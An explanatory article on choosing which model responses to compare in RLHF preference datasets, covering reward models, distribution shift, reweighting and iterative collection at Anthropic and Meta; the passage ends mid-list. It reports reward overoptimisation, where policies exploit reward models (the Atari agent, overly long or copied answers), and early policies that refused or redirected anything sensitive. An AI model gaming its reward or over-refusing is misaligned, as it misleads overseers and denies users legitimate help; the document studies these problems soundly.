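# Selecting model responses to compare in preference datasets

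## How comparisons of responses train a model

A preference dataset is a collection of comparisons. Each comparison contains a prompt, two responses from language models, and a label for the one a judge preferred. The judge is traditionally a person, though many developers now use another language model. Companies that build AI assistants use these datasets to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers the way people want. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, which gives any response a score meant to predict human preference, and then train the assistant to produce responses that score well.

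Someone has to choose which two responses a judge will compare. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) observe in *PILAF* that research has given this step much less attention than the training that follows it, although expert labels are expensive and the reward model depends on them. Following one comparison through the whole process helps show what depends on this choice.

### From a prompt to a label

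A language model responds to a prompt, such as "Why is the sky blue? Explain it to a six-year-old," one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole response. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all its possible responses to a prompt. Researchers call the model they are training the policy, and write π(a | x) for the probability that it produces response a to prompt x.

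Running the policy twice on the same prompt usually gives two different responses. How much they differ depends on a setting called temperature. The model outputs a number called a logit for each possible token, and the software divides the logits by the temperature T before converting them to probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the first has a logit 2 higher than the second. The software picks the first token 98% of the time at T = 0.5, 88% at T = 1, and 73% at T = 2. A low temperature therefore tends to give two nearly identical responses, while a high one gives more variety but also more odd choices.

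Say response a tells the child that sunlight is a mix of colours and that air bounces the blue part around the most. Response b is equally correct but relies on the phrase "Rayleigh scattering" without explaining it. The judge picks a, which completes the comparison.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI project that ran this whole process on a language model, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) initially asked people to score responses numerically. People struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and comparisons proved almost as useful in tests on synthetic tasks. The judges instead chose the best of four responses, which spreads the effort of reading the prompt over more candidates, though comparing two is more common. Some projects also ask how strongly the judge prefers one response, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers usually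 reduce the answer to a plain choice before training (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

### What the reward model learns

The reward model is normally a language model too, with an added final layer that outputs a single number, r(a), for a response a to the prompt at hand. Training it requires some assumption about how scores relate to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

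P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, the judge has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or a 73% chance that the judge prefers the higher-scoring response. A gap of 3 gives a 95% chance, so about one judgement in twenty should still go the other way.

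Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison it reduces the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives the jargon-laden response b a score of 1.5 and the preferred response a a score of 0.5. The gap, a's score minus b's, is −1, so the reward model assigned a 27% probability to the judge's choice, and the loss is 1.31. The update raises the score of a and lowers that of b, in proportion to the remaining 73%. If a had scored 1 point higher than b, the loss would have been 0.31 and the update would have been proportional to 0.27. If a had scored 3 points higher, both numbers would have been about 0.05, so a comparison that the reward model already predicts confidently and correctly hardly changes it. Developers repeat this over thousands of comparisons, typically in a single pass, because further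 passes risk overfitting. They then measure reward model accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt would not change any predicted probability, so a reward of 2 has no meaning by itself. Ziegler and colleagues fixed the scale by convention, shifting and rescaling the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's responses.

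The label is also relative. Lambert points out that the chosen response need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown. Both explanations of the blue sky could be excellent, or both could be wrong and one merely clearer. In either case, the reward model can still learn from the difference between them, provided the label is sound.

A reward model can only learn from the differences in its data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the expected loss equals a constant plus an average of the errors in the predicted preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. A pair that never appears has a weight of zero. If judges compare short answers only with short answers and long ones only with long ones, the labels don't determine how the two groups rank against each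 other. The reward model will still score both, and the difference between their scores will depend on how the network extrapolates. Sometimes that extrapolation is good. If a beats b and b beats c, the scores put a above c without a direct comparison. But this requires a chain of comparisons connecting the responses, or at least features they share.

Pukdee and colleagues also measured how much the source of the comparisons matters. They trained four simple reward models of the same design, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset, and tested them on held-out pairs from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. The test labels came from a gold reward model, a strong reward model that stands in for human judges. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave an accuracy of 82%. Training on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons, gave 74%, and the other two fell in between. The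 datasets differ in their prompts and judges as well as their responses, so the choice of responses may account for only part of the eight-point gap.

The Bradley–Terry model simplifies human preferences. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it assumes that preferences are transitive, that a single number captures them, that only the difference in that number matters, and that judgements are independent of one another and of who makes them. These assumptions often fail in practice. When Ziegler and colleagues labelled four-way comparisons themselves, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing, and they agreed with their hired labellers less often. Some of that disagreement is the noise that the formula allows for when two responses have similar rewards, but some presumably arises because people want different things, which a single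 score can only average over.

### Training the policy

Once the reward model is trained, it replaces the human judge. The policy produces a response to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, the reward model scored two million responses per training run. For the simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, it was trained on only 5,000 human comparisons, or one for about every 400 responses it scored.

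Left to itself, such a process will find responses that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, and maximise the average of

r(a) − β log[π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)]

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a response that is 20 times as likely under the current policy as under the reference model has its reward reduced by 0.3. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, so researchers call this a KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues argued that the penalty keeps the responses varied and coherent, and stops the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. A reward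 model loses accuracy on responses unlike those it was trained on, a problem known as distribution shift.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is one of two common ways to use preferences without reinforcement learning. It trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. It uses the loss given above but replaces the score r(a) with β log[π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)], so each update makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model.

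In best-of-N sampling, the software draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy. Many papers call this rejection sampling. Lambert uses that name only when developers then fine-tune the model on the responses they kept. He reports that developers doing this typically draw 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0.

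### Choosing which responses to compare

During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. The responses for the next batch of comparisons can come from any checkpoint or from a different model. In the strict reinforcement learning sense, data is on-policy only if it comes from the policy as it stands at the current update. Human labelling is too slow for that, so people who work with preference data use the term more loosely. They call a comparison on-policy if its responses come from the model in training or its latest checkpoint, and off-policy if they come from an older checkpoint or another model. Some papers also count responses from any closely related model as on-policy, so it helps to check how a paper uses the term.

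Developers make four choices before any labelling. They choose which model answers, set the sampling, including the temperature, and decide which two of the available responses go to the judge. They also decide when to collect new comparisons from a newer model. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that choices about pairs determine which distinctions the reward model can learn.

All four can be treated as a single object, the joint distribution from which a pair comes, which Feng and colleagues write as μ. Here μ(a, b | x) is the probability that the judge sees responses a and b when the prompt is x. The judge's decision does not affect μ. The reward model's loss is then the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over prompts, pairs drawn from μ, and the judge's choices.

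The simplest case, and according to Feng and colleagues the commonest in academic papers, draws both responses independently from the current policy:

μ(a, b | x) = π(a | x) π(b | x)

Replacing the second factor with π_ref(b | x) compares responses from the current policy with responses from the model it started from. Sampling from a pool of several models makes μ a weighted mixture of such products, and changing the temperature changes the factors. Selecting among sampled responses breaks the product form. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee and Balcan, 2026) analyses a widely used recipe in which developers draw N candidate responses and pair the best with a rejected one, so whether a response reaches the dataset depends on the other candidates. Renewing the data changes μ over time, and a dataset built up over several rounds mixes its successive versions.

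The choice of μ can greatly affect how many comparisons contain responses that differ in a particular behaviour. Suppose the starting model cites a source in 1% of its responses, whatever the prompt. If developers draw both responses in each pair independently from that model, exactly one cites a source in about 2% of pairs (2 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 200 of 10,000 comparisons. Now suppose training raises the citation rate to 30%. With the same judges and labelling budget, exactly one response cites a source in 42% of pairs from the newer model, or 4,200 of 10,000. If the developers never collect new comparisons, the reward model has to score a policy that cites sources in nearly a third of its responses, using what it learned from only the original 200 pairs that differ on this point.

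## Why a reward model loses accuracy as the policy changes

After the policy changes, the reward model may have seen too few comparisons relevant to the new responses, as in the citation example. Collecting more comparisons from the original policy does not always help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even an unlimited number of them can leave the reward model with the wrong parameters for the new policy.

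### A reward model that fits only the old responses

Suppose responses to a prompt differ only in their level of detail, a, and the true reward is 4a − a². More detail improves a response up to a = 2 and makes it worse after that. Judges choose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model can only represent straight lines, so its score is wa for some slope w.

The initial policy writes terse responses, with values of *a* spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true reward rises throughout that range, so the more detailed response in a pair is always better. The best-fitting slope is about 3, and the resulting line ranks every pair from the initial policy correctly.

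Reinforcement learning against this line increases a without limit. When a is between 2 and 3, the true reward falls as detail increases, and the reward model ranks every pair in this range wrongly. For example, two responses with a = 2.2 and a = 2.8 have true rewards of 3.96 and 3.36, so judges would prefer the less detailed one 65% of the time. The reward model predicts an 86% chance that they prefer the more detailed one.

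A million more pairs from the initial policy would only make the estimated slope of 3 more precise. Fitting the line to pairs from the new policy instead gives a slope of about −1, which ranks all the new pairs correctly and all the old ones wrongly. With equal numbers of old and new pairs, the slope is still positive. It becomes negative only when new pairs make up at least about 70% of the data.

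### The general argument

Write π₁ for the initial policy and πᵢ for the policy after some training. Let L₁(θ) be the average loss of a reward model with parameters θ on labelled pairs from π₁, and Lᵢ(θ) its average loss on labelled pairs from πᵢ. Ackermann and colleagues call the parameters that minimise L₁ θ°, and those that minimise Lᵢ θ*. By definition,

Lᵢ(θ°) ≥ Lᵢ(θ*)

As comparisons from π₁ accumulate, the fitted reward model approaches the performance of θ°, but nothing in the data moves it towards θ*. In the example, θ° is a slope of 3 and θ* is a slope of −1. The reward model's error carries over to the policy trained on its scores, so even unlimited comparisons and training may not produce the best policy.

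The loss of accuracy depends on both covariate shift and misspecification. Under covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Here, the policy produces different responses, but judges would still make the same choice between any given two. Misspecification means that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preference exactly. Ackermann and colleagues regard misspecification as the normal case.

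### When old comparisons are enough

If the reward model in the example has one more parameter, so that its score is w₁a + w₂a², it can represent the true reward. With unlimited training pairs between 0 and 1, it recovers both coefficients, so it also ranks pairs between 2 and 3 correctly, even though it was not trained on any. The true reward minimises the loss on any set of pairs, so the best fit no longer depends on which policy generated the responses. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) describes it as a known result in statistics that ordinary fitting needs no correction for the shift if the model class contains the truth. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of such problems, no method does better than ordinary fitting on the old data, up to a constant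 factor.

Both results leave open how much data the fit needs. The second paper's error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n examples, but it also includes a factor that grows when the old data carry little information about what matters under the new distribution. That factor is large in the detail example because the quadratic reward model is fitted to only a narrow stretch of the curve. For the same number of pairs, its error in the slope is more than ten times as large between 2 and 3 as between 0 and 1. Adding more old pairs reduces the error, but very slowly.

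A larger network can represent more reward functions, so it presumably suffers less from misspecification. But size can't help if no way of scoring individual responses matches human preferences. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the best-fitting reward then depends on the policy that wrote the responses, even with unlimited data. In one of their examples, a group with equal numbers of three types of judge prefers response B to A, A to C, and C to B, each with probability 2/3. If the policy nearly always writes B, almost every pair of different responses contains B, and the fitted scores put C first and A last. If the policy nearly always writes A, the scores fitted to the same judges' preferences put B first and C last.

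A reward model does not always lose accuracy as the policy trains. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a language-model judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct as the reward. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers from a small policy, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true share of correct answers, even though the judge's calibration data included none of that policy's answers. The setting was favourable because the run was short and an answer key, rather than human preferences, determined what counted as correct.

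### Overoptimisation

Researchers noticed the problem before they had this explanation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind research agenda, reproduced an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues recommended collecting feedback while the agent trains, so that people can correct loopholes as the agent finds them. They also wanted reward models to be accurate beyond the current policy's responses, because accuracy on behaviour the agent has never tried steers it towards good options and away from bad ones.

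Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect systematically. Human labels would have cost too much, so a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of them. They then optimised policies against these smaller models and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, following simple curves in d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one:

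best-of-N sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-N sampling, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it still held when they increased N to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses moving outside the reward model's training distribution. They give the example of a reward model trained where longer answers are always better, which keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Independent, normally distributed noise in the reward model's score can't explain the fall. Selecting for high scores would partly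 select for high noise, but the true reward would still rise. If the noise had the same variance as the true reward, the true reward would rise half as much as the score on average.

More comparisons reduced overoptimisation in their experiments, even though the comparisons came from the same kind of initial responses. Too little data must therefore have caused part of the overoptimisation, and only the rest can be due to the permanent gap that Ackermann and colleagues describe. Larger reward models also reduced overoptimisation, as one would expect if they are less misspecified.

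In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early. It did not increase the true reward at a given distance from the initial policy, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Their formula suggests that retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons along the way would help, but they did not test this. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, and α and β stay constant, the formula predicts a final true reward that is higher by βd log k.

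### Human comparisons at Anthropic

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested for overoptimisation by splitting Anthropic's human preference comparisons in half, training a reward model on each half, and training a policy against one of the two. Both reward models gave the policy similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training scored it increasingly higher than the other. The test probably understates the problem, because both halves came from the same distribution and the two models could share errors caused by gaps in it.

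Crowdworkers who compared successive versions of a later policy found less improvement than the reward model had predicted. Much of the gap came from a change in the conversations. During training, the policy added one response to a conversation that other models had written, whereas in the crowdworkers' tests the models under comparison wrote every turn. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, call a change in the inputs prompt shift and a change in how models answer them response shift. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates the two similarly in its theory. Collecting fresh responses to old prompts addresses only response shift.

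A reward model can also lose accuracy because the task has become harder. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate on pairs in which both responses scored highly. They note that good responses were scarce in the training data, which is a form of distribution shift. But two good responses also tend to have similar scores, and telling sophisticated responses apart may take more ability. A drop in accuracy on a better policy's responses therefore can't be attributed entirely to distribution shift.

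A labelling instruction can create a gap in preference data, as happened with Anthropic's red-teaming data. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses. At each turn they chose the more harmful of two candidates, and the conversation continued from that response, so that Anthropic could explore its models' weaknesses thoroughly. The labels still identified the less harmful response in each pair, but every choice steered the conversation towards worse behaviour. As a result, beyond the first turn, the data contained little about how a thoughtful assistant would handle a harmful request.

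Early in the project, Bai and colleagues compared the policy's scores during training with the scores of the responses in the comparison data. The policy's helpfulness scores stayed well within the range of the data, but its harmlessness scores reached the upper tail, where the reward model had seen few examples. Many policies from this period gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues had hoped the model would act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. They concluded that the data taught models only what not to do.

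The high scores may have been correct. Bai and colleagues accept that a flat refusal may be the least harmful response, in which case the policy had learned an easy task too well and neglected helpfulness. They partly fixed the behaviour by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. For the data, they recommended that annotators choose the better response instead. When they first tried this, some crowdworkers found it confusing to provoke harmful replies and then choose the least harmful one.

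### Reweighting old comparisons

Several groups have tried to adapt reward models without new labels. Ackermann and colleagues use importance weighting, a standard correction for covariate shift. Old comparisons that the current policy would be more likely to produce count for more in the loss, and the others count for less. The weight of a pair (a, b) is

w = [πᵢ(a | x) πᵢ(b | x)] / [π₁(a | x) π₁(b | x)]

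The chance that a judge prefers a to b is the same whichever policy wrote them, so it cancels out of w. Multiplying each old comparison's loss by w makes the average loss over pairs from π₁ equal the average loss over pairs from πᵢ. With unlimited data, minimising this weighted loss gives a reward model that performs as well as θ* on the new policy's pairs. The correction requires that π₁ could have produced any response that πᵢ produces. Language models formally meet this condition because they give every response a probability above zero.

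In practice that probability may be far too small. If one in a thousand of the initial policy's responses in the detail example had a value of a between 2 and 3, only one pair in a million would have both responses in that range. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons would probably contain no such pairs, and weighting can't add them.

The weights also vary enormously. If training has raised the probability of each token in a 100-token response by 10%, the response is about 14,000 times as likely as before, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of about 190 million. If training has instead lowered each token's probability by 10%, the pair's weight is less than one billionth. A few comparisons can then determine the whole fit. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest weight, so if that weight doubles, it takes four times as many comparisons to keep the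 bound's sampling term constant.

They therefore flatten the weights heavily in their language model experiments, capping each weight at 10 and then raising it to the power 0.001. The two extreme weights above become about 1.002 and 0.979, so the reward model trains on something very close to the original, unweighted data.

The full method trains the policy on 100,000 samples, retrains the reward model with the new weights, and repeats. At each stage, it also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the initial one. A gold reward model labelled the comparisons and judged the results. The scores below are win rates against reference responses on TL;DR (Reddit posts to summarise) and a shortened version of AlpacaFarm (chatbot requests).

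| Task and base model | Standard reinforcement learning | One reweighting | Two reweightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B (mean of three runs) | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains also appeared on TL;DR when GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the labels and judged the results. The win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4% after two reweightings. No human judged any of these responses.

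Much of the improvement seems to come from changing the KL penalty. In a single run on TL;DR, standard training reached 59.6%. Changing the penalty's reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one reweighting and 71.7% with two, so the reweighted reward models added about one to four points, on a task where results varied by two or three points between runs. Ackermann and colleagues reported reward model accuracy only for a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and unflattened weights. In that problem, accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and reweighting restored it near the new policy. This confirms the theory where the weights are manageable, but there is only weak evidence that the same thing happens in language models.

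### Using unlabelled responses

*Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents MetaRM, a method that combines the old comparisons with unlabelled responses from the current policy. Each training step first temporarily adjusts the reward model so that its scores for different new responses to the same prompt are further apart. It then computes the ordinary loss on old comparisons using the adjusted parameters, and applies the resulting update to the original parameters. This is meant to make the reward model learn most from old comparisons that also help it separate new responses.

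A reward model can separate responses without ranking them correctly. In the detail example, slopes of 3 and −3 spread the scores of new responses equally far apart, and the upward slope fits the old labels better, so MetaRM's training would not favour reversing it. Dou and colleagues motivate the method by showing that a reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt move closer together during reinforcement learning, which they interpret as a loss of ability to distinguish responses. Their measurements also show that reinforcement learning makes the policy's responses less diverse, so some of the narrowing may be appropriate.

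MetaRM improved policies in tests with Llama 2 7B that used Anthropic's comparisons and Reddit summaries. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, human evaluators preferred the first-round policy to the model before reinforcement learning in 44% of cases, with many ties. The figure rose to 69% in the third round and fell to 65% in the fourth. For summaries, it peaked at 77% in the fourth round and fell to 69% in the fifth. Each figure is based on only 100 prompts, so the declines could be due to chance, though they appeared on all three tasks. Dou and colleagues measured reward model accuracy only on held-out comparisons from the old data, where MetaRM matched ordinary training, so it is unknown whether MetaRM ranked the new policy's responses more accurately.

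*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes giving the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal activations behind a response, along with the text. These states change as the policy changes, so the reward model receives current information without full retraining. They may help it detect that a response is unfamiliar, but to learn that judges prefer a = 2.2 to a = 2.8, it would still need a label from that range or the ability to extrapolate the curve.

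## Collecting comparisons in repeated rounds

The methods above reuse labels that judges gave to an older policy's responses. Developers who can afford new labels instead collect human comparisons of the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model, train a new policy against it, and repeat.

### One round from start to finish

A round begins when developers connect their latest models to a chat interface for annotators. An annotator writes a message, sees two responses and picks one. In the interface that Bai and colleagues built at Anthropic, the conversation then continues from the chosen response, and a typical conversation yields about four comparisons. Because annotators are writing to the current models, each round collects new prompts as well as new responses, so it can reduce both prompt shift and response shift.

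Before any training, the developers set aside part of the batch as a test set. They use it to measure how accurate the existing reward model is on the new policy's responses, and later to check whether retraining helped. They add the rest of the batch to the comparisons from earlier rounds and train a new reward model on the combined data.

The developers then train the next policy against that reward model, which requires many prompts but no further labels. Bai and colleagues took 137,000 prompts from their comparison data and had a large language model write another 369,000, using about ten good human queries as examples. If the new policy passes its evaluations, the developers deploy it to the annotators and start the next round.

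### Why developers collect in batches

Developers could instead collect every comparison at the start, or update the reward model continuously while the policy trains. Ziegler and colleagues tried both. In the continuous version, people labelled the policy's responses during reinforcement learning. The software kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with the labelling company, Scale AI, and paused training whenever the labels fell behind schedule. After n of the N training episodes (one response each), the number of labels had to reach

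l(n) = L₀ + (L − L₀)[1 − (1 − n/N)²]

Here L₀ is the number of labels collected before training and L is the final total. Under this schedule, 75% of the labels due during training had to be in by halfway through the run. The researchers trained a reward model before the run and retrained it 19 times during it, each time starting from the original language model and making a single pass through all the labels collected so far.

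Whether this helped depended on the task. For continuing a story in a given style, 5,000 labels collected continuously and 5,000 collected at the start gave equally good policies. Judges preferred the policy trained on the fixed dataset 50% of the time when the aim was a cheerful tone and 48% when it was vivid description. For summaries, with 60,000 labels each way, the continuously updated policy won on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, according to the detailed results. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.)

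The summary result is weaker than it looks because each figure compares only two training runs. In the same set of tests, a policy trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time on Reddit posts, though more labels should not have made the policy worse. Continuous collection also did better on news articles when Ziegler and colleagues measured how many words and phrases the summaries shared with human-written ones, but they warn that the gap could be largely noise.

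OpenAI's researchers still considered continuous collection necessary for their best summaries, but they decided not to use it again. It tied labelling, reward model training and policy training into one system, so a bug in any part stopped all three, and the team often had to switch to a fixed dataset to find it. Quality control was also difficult because labels typically had to come back within about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). By the time the company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have been trained on that person's labels.

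The judges strongly favoured summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy. The policy learned to copy, and the researchers did not notice the judges' preference in time to correct it. Collecting new comparisons kept the reward model up to date with the policy but could not correct the judges' bias.

Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting comparisons in batches as the middle ground. Developers collect a batch, train the reward model, freeze it while they train the policy, and then sample responses for the next batch. Labeling can take days, which leaves time to check the labels, and the team can test each component separately. However, between batches the policy's responses become less like the data the reward model was trained on.

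A few rounds may give most of the benefit of continuous updating. Gao and colleagues predict, but have not tested, that k rounds would raise the true reward by βd log k over a single round. If they are right, five rounds would add about 1.6βd, and doubling that gain would take 25 rounds in total.

### Anthropic's three sources of comparisons

Bai and colleagues moved from a fixed dataset to collecting comparisons in repeated rounds during a single project. They group their comparisons by the kind of model that wrote the responses, which nearly always had 52 billion parameters.

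| Source | What produced the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | An early model trained to behave as if its prompt contained examples of good conversations | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-N | The same kind of model, usually keeping the best of 16 responses | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A succession of policies trained with RLHF | 22,000 | None |

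The best-of-N stage gave annotators better responses before there was a new policy to deploy. A reward model trained on the base comparisons picked the highest-scoring of the 16 candidates. This changes the distribution of responses only moderately, with a KL divergence from the original model of at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8. Reinforcement learning can raise this divergence above 25. Generating 16 candidates slowed the interface, so Anthropic raised the crowdworkers' pay.

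The online stage lasted about five weeks, with new models roughly every week. Bai and colleagues hoped this stage would supply comparisons between high-scoring responses, where their reward models were least reliable. They call the process "iterated online RLHF", but note that this use of "online" is unusual because they trained a new model in each round instead of continuing to train the same one.

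Reinforcement learning concentrates a policy's probability on fewer responses, so two samples from the trained policy may be nearly identical in the next round, and comparing them teaches the reward model little. Bai and colleagues therefore deployed several checkpoints at once, some from different points in one training run and some from different rounds. They thought this might make the data more varied, but did not report testing it. Deploying several checkpoints also showed them which ones the crowdworkers preferred.

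The online comparisons contain no red-teaming data, so the reward model received new comparisons only for helpfulness, although the policy was also learning harmlessness, where the earlier mismatch had been larger. More red-teaming might not have helped much if annotators were still told to choose the more harmful response.

### Llama 2's weekly batches

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger effort at Meta. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two variants of the chat model. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches and trained five successive policies, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. The batches grew as more annotators joined and became faster.

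| Batch | Comparisons in the batch | Share of the final total collected so far | Average response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 0.4% | 159 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 6.3% | 183 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 19.8% | 210 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 45.1% | 230 |
| 12 | 181,293 | 67.5% | 251 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 100% | 259 |

Half of the batches thus supplied only a fifth of the data. This suits a project whose policy keeps improving, because most of the labelling budget goes to responses from later models. The early batches were still needed to train those later models.

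Touvron and colleagues explain that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it is not exposed to the new kinds of response. They therefore considered it important to collect comparisons from the latest versions of the chat model before each new round of tuning. New labels arrived more often than new policies, with fourteen batches of comparisons for five policies.

Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing, which was 18% of the first batch but 0.4% of the last. Pooling these test sets gives every batch equal weight, so a reward model's average accuracy on the pool reflects its performance over the whole project. Measuring how well it judges the current policy's responses would require using the latest test set separately.

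The team also checked each new policy for regression by sampling both it and its predecessor in the next annotation round. Comparisons between the two train the reward model and also show which policy annotators prefer, so the check requires no extra labels. With 5,000 such comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is about 0.7 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a 52% win rate from a tie. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had likewise added the comparisons that measured their policy's progress to the reward model's training data.

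Touvron and colleagues scored policies with their latest reward models for faster checks between annotation rounds. Because the policies might learn to exploit these models, they also used a more general reward model trained on a range of public datasets. The two kinds of score had not diverged. They suggested that repeated updates might be the reason, but did not train a policy without updates for comparison.

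The prompts and annotators also changed between batches. Meta asked annotators to start with fairly simple prompts and move on to harder ones, and it deliberately collected more long conversations over time. At Anthropic, the group of crowdworkers changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues suspect that their quality improved. A difference between an early and a late batch can therefore reflect the prompts or the annotators as well as the policy.

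### What carries over to the next round

Developers generally keep the data from each round but discard the trained reward model, then train a new one from the original language model on all the data collected so far. Retraining is quick because there are relatively few human labels. It also prevents one round's mistaken reward model from becoming the starting point for the next, though that model still influences the dataset through the responses generated by the policy trained with it.

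Meta kept old comparisons and public datasets in the reward model's training data throughout. It had begun with about 1.5 million public comparisons because it had few of its own. Touvron and colleagues saw no harm from keeping the public data later, even though they reasoned that the reward model only needed to score Llama 2's responses. They thought the data might help the reward model generalise and make it harder to exploit.

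Meta adjusted the mix of training data for each reward model. It trained the helpfulness reward model on all of its helpfulness comparisons, plus an equal amount of data drawn from its safety comparisons and the public datasets. It trained the safety reward model mainly on safety comparisons from Meta and Anthropic, with 10% helpfulness data. The helpfulness data was especially useful for comparisons in which both responses were safe.

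If the comparisons from every round are kept, the newest ones are a minority. Meta's last batch made up 18% of its own data, and the comparisons from Anthropic's RLHF policies made up 19% of its helpfulness data. Both shares are far below the 70% that the straight-line reward model in the example needed. The example shows that adding new comparisons to a large pool may only partly correct a reward model, particularly if the model is too simple. It doesn't show that Meta's and Anthropic's shares were too low, because a large network can fit old and new responses together far better than a straight line can.

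Old responses can also matter for training the policy. Until RLHF-V4, Meta trained its policies by fine-tuning them on best-of-N responses, at first using only those from the preceding version. RLHF-V3, trained only on samples from RLHF-V2, became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming lines of poetry. Touvron and colleagues then included the best responses from all earlier versions, which they say fixed the problem, though they give no figures.

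### A formal scheme with two policies

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, turn this practice into a mathematical scheme. Developers begin with a dataset D₀ of existing comparisons, which may be empty, and plan T rounds of m comparisons each. In round t they:

1. choose two policies, π¹ₜ and π²ₜ, using D₀ and the comparisons from all earlier rounds;
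2. draw m prompts, and for each prompt x draw one response from each policy;
3. ask a judge which response is better, and add the m new comparisons to the data.

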